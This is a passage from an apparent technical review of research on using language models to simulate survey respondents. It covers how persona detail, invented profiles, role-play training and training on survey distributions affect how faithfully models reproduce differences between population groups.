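In principle, adding an attribute should make simulated people more distinct. Suppose that men average 3 on a question and women 4. Adding education might split the men into groups averaging 2.5 and 3.5, and the women into groups averaging 3.5 and 4.5. If the groups are of equal size, the variance of their averages doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. In a real population, extra information can never reduce this variance:

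$$\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid A]\big)\le\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid A,B]\big)$$

Here *Y* is the answer, *A* stands for the attributes already known, *B* is the new attribute, and *E*[*Y* | *A*] is the average answer among people with attributes *A*.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports the opposite inside language models as personas grow from an age and a gender to richer profiles. At each level of detail, the model played every persona and answered the same questions on subjects such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the numbers the model's final layer produced across each persona's answers to get one point per persona, then measured the distances between the points.

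In Qwen-72B-Vision-Instruct, the average distance fell from 14.38 with age and gender alone to 9.79 with five attributes and 5.41 at the richest level. (The paper elsewhere gives the last figure as 5.90, which fits its stated reduction of 59%.) The distance fell by 54% to 59% in the three instruction-tuned models for which the paper reports reductions, and by about 23% to 35% in their base versions. Lengthening the descriptions without changing their attributes did not steadily reduce the distance, so prompt length does not fully explain the drop.

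These distances may not reliably reflect behaviour. If richer personas give longer answers, averaging over more words could smooth out random differences and bring the points closer together. Comparing the distance between personas with the distance between one persona's repeated answers would help rule this out.

The same study also tested whether the models' behaviour reproduces strong disagreements between pairs of groups in real data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and website ratings. The highest correlation was 0.30, for Qwen3-8B-Base on political opinions, and GPT-4o's correlation on website ratings was −0.37. But the researchers selected the pairs with the largest human disagreements, which left less variation for a model to predict. They also searched groups defined by up to four attributes, so some of those disagreements may have been due to chance in small samples. The models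 probably reproduce group differences somewhat better than these correlations suggest.

Adding detail to a persona does not always make its predictions more accurate. In a test of whether brands' social media posts would attract high or low engagement, personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time. Detailed customer profiles were right 52.7% of the time when a model generated them and 50.7% when experts defined them. These predictions concerned the whole audience, so they show that the longer profiles were less useful for this task but don't show whether they misrepresented particular groups.

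These results are consistent with the finding that interviews and past survey answers help models predict individuals. Those profiles recorded what real people had said, and people's statements about their lives contain clues to their other opinions. The personas in the distance experiment instead combined attributes from a list. Adding facts to a profile might also bring the model's answers closer to the person's own while weakening the effect of any one fact. Zhou and colleagues found that a single trait had less effect when they placed it in a long description.

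Combining education with gender kept the model's answers relatively close to human answers, while adding income or political identity often made the match worse. This suggests that describing a persona's finances in more detail may not help restore its class. However, the researchers found these combinations by searching for ones that scored well on their tasks, so they may not work elsewhere.

### Letting a model write the details

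Researchers who know only a few facts about a population often ask a model to invent the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared personas with four levels of invented detail. The simplest had an age, sex, race and state drawn from census data. For the second level, a model added measurable facts such as income and occupation. For the third, it also added political views, habits and other subjective traits. The most elaborate personas were free-form descriptions. Six open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, wrote about a million personas in all.

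The more details models invented for the personas, the further left the simulated electorate moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the personas based only on census data came closest to the 2024 presidential election result, while in the most extreme simulation every state voted Democratic. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another played them.

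Outside politics, personas with more invented detail were also more likely to prefer a low-emission car that cost $10,000 more, to value a liberal arts degree over a scientific or technical one, and to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the answers shifted but not that they were wrong. One possible explanation for the shift is that the descriptions became more cheerful as the models added detail, often mentioning family, community and pride but rarely hardship. Profiles that leave out hardship are also likely to understate how poorer people differ from others.

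The census-only personas produced a good election map, but this does not show that the model distinguished between young and old voters or between rich and poor ones, because a persona's state is itself a strong clue to how that state votes.

The people a model invents can be unrepresentative before they answer any question. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire to five models, all now old, and asked them to invent a person to fit each set. GPT-4o made 99% of its personas white and 0.1% conservative, while GPT-3.5 produced no conservatives. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and rule-breaking, the share of GPT-4o's personas that were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%.

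The questionnaire answers came from an earlier simulation of a mostly female group aged about 19, which may explain some of the models' preference for young characters but is unlikely to explain the near-absence of conservatives. Both studies suggest that researchers should take attributes from real respondents, as Argyle and colleagues did, rather than from a model.

### Training models to play characters

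Xiao and colleagues compared models trained for role-play with the general-purpose models they were built from. In both model families, role-play training lowered coverage, the share of real people who had a similar persona on the personality test. Coverage fell from 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 in Qwen3 32B to 0.56 in CoSER-Qwen-32B. Both role-play models also stated politics and class less often in their introductions.

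HER-32B, which had both persona training and reinforcement learning, improved only superficially on Qwen3 32B, the model it came from. It named class slightly more often, but its coverage was only 0.38.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. CoSER-Llama-8B was trained on literary characters, who would not be expected to resemble a population sample. Xiao and colleagues trained their own CoSER-Qwen-32B to approximate an intermediate stage of HER-32B, so the difference between those two models may not come from reinforcement learning alone. The loss of variety also depended on the task. After persona training, the effective number of answer options the Llama model used fell from 3.36 to 1.36 out of five on the personality test but rose from 2.99 to 4.27 on the moral disputes.

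### Training on a country's average answers

Survey data seems a better training source than fiction. Da Silva and colleagues tested CultureLLM, which trains a model on survey questions and paraphrases of them, with one target answer per question for each country. They trained German and Mexican versions of their six open-weight models (2 to 31 billion parameters) and tested them on the same four survey questions as before, none of which had appeared in the training.

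Training on Mexican data moved the average answer of Mexican personas closer to the real average by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the overall fidelity score, which also depends on differences between groups within Mexico, fell by 0.010. Training on German data moved German personas' average further from the real one by 0.084 and lowered fidelity by 0.021. In both countries, fidelity improved in only 18 of 48 comparisons.

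The loss came mainly from groups becoming too alike. The median score for the size of group differences fell from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico and from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany, while the score for putting the differences in the right places hardly changed. This is unsurprising, since a single target answer per question gives a model no information about how Mexicans disagree with one another.

Training on text written by members of a group has not solved the problem either. Williams and colleagues tested versions of Phi-3 trained on forums such as r/AskAGerman, where members answer questions addressed to their group. These models were no better than persona prompts at reproducing which opinions people tend to hold together.

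### Training on how groups divide

The best results come from training on the full range of answers within each group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, used 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, about 70,000 distributions in all. The model reads a question and a description of a group, then assigns a probability to each option. Training adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

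$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,p)=\sum_a h(a)\ln\frac{h(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here *h*(*a*) is the share of the group that chose option *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the model's probability for it. If a group splits evenly between two options, a model that predicts 60% and 40% has a divergence of 0.02, while one that predicts 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.51. The measure therefore penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to an answer that many people choose.

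The researchers tested the trained models on Pew surveys about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table compares their results with those of the best prompt tried on each untrained model. It shows the average earth mover's distance from people's answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
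|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| *Equal probability for every option* | *0.178* | | *0.208* | |
| *Another sample of people* | *0.031* | | *0.033* | |

Training reduced the distance by 32% to 42% in these comparisons. Two samples of people would not match exactly either, so no model could be expected to reach zero. For Llama 3 70B, training removed 41% of the avoidable error on the Pew questions and 50% on the General Social Survey. The models also improved for groups that were not in their training data.

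Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how Americans in general answer surveys rather than how groups differ, because Llama 2 7B was barely more accurate before training than giving every option the same probability. But Suh and colleagues also found that the pattern of disagreement between groups moved closer to the human one, a kind of evidence that the other remedies lack. A further check would be to give the trained model the wrong group's description and measure how much its accuracy falls.

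*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) applies the same idea to countries, training models on the distribution of answers in each one. The trained models also improved on countries and questions they had not seen, but new questions were harder than new countries. This limits the method's usefulness for pollsters, who usually know which population they want to study and need to ask it something new.

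da Silva and colleagues tried both kinds of distribution training on one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking. Training on country distributions raised the median fidelity score from 0.259 to 0.330. The gain was uneven, with three of eight tests improving, three getting worse and two staying at zero. Some of the test questions had also appeared in the training data for most of the countries. The median score for putting group differences in the right places rose only from 0.055 to 0.082.

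Training on the American groups lowered median fidelity to 0.167, which suggests that what a model learns about American groups may not carry over to other populations. The result does not refute Suh and colleagues, because their data described groups within the United States, while this test used groups from five countries.

Both methods train a model only to choose among fixed options. A model could learn how richer and poorer people's views on taxes differ and still introduce every persona the same way, because the training doesn't reward it for expressing class in its own words.
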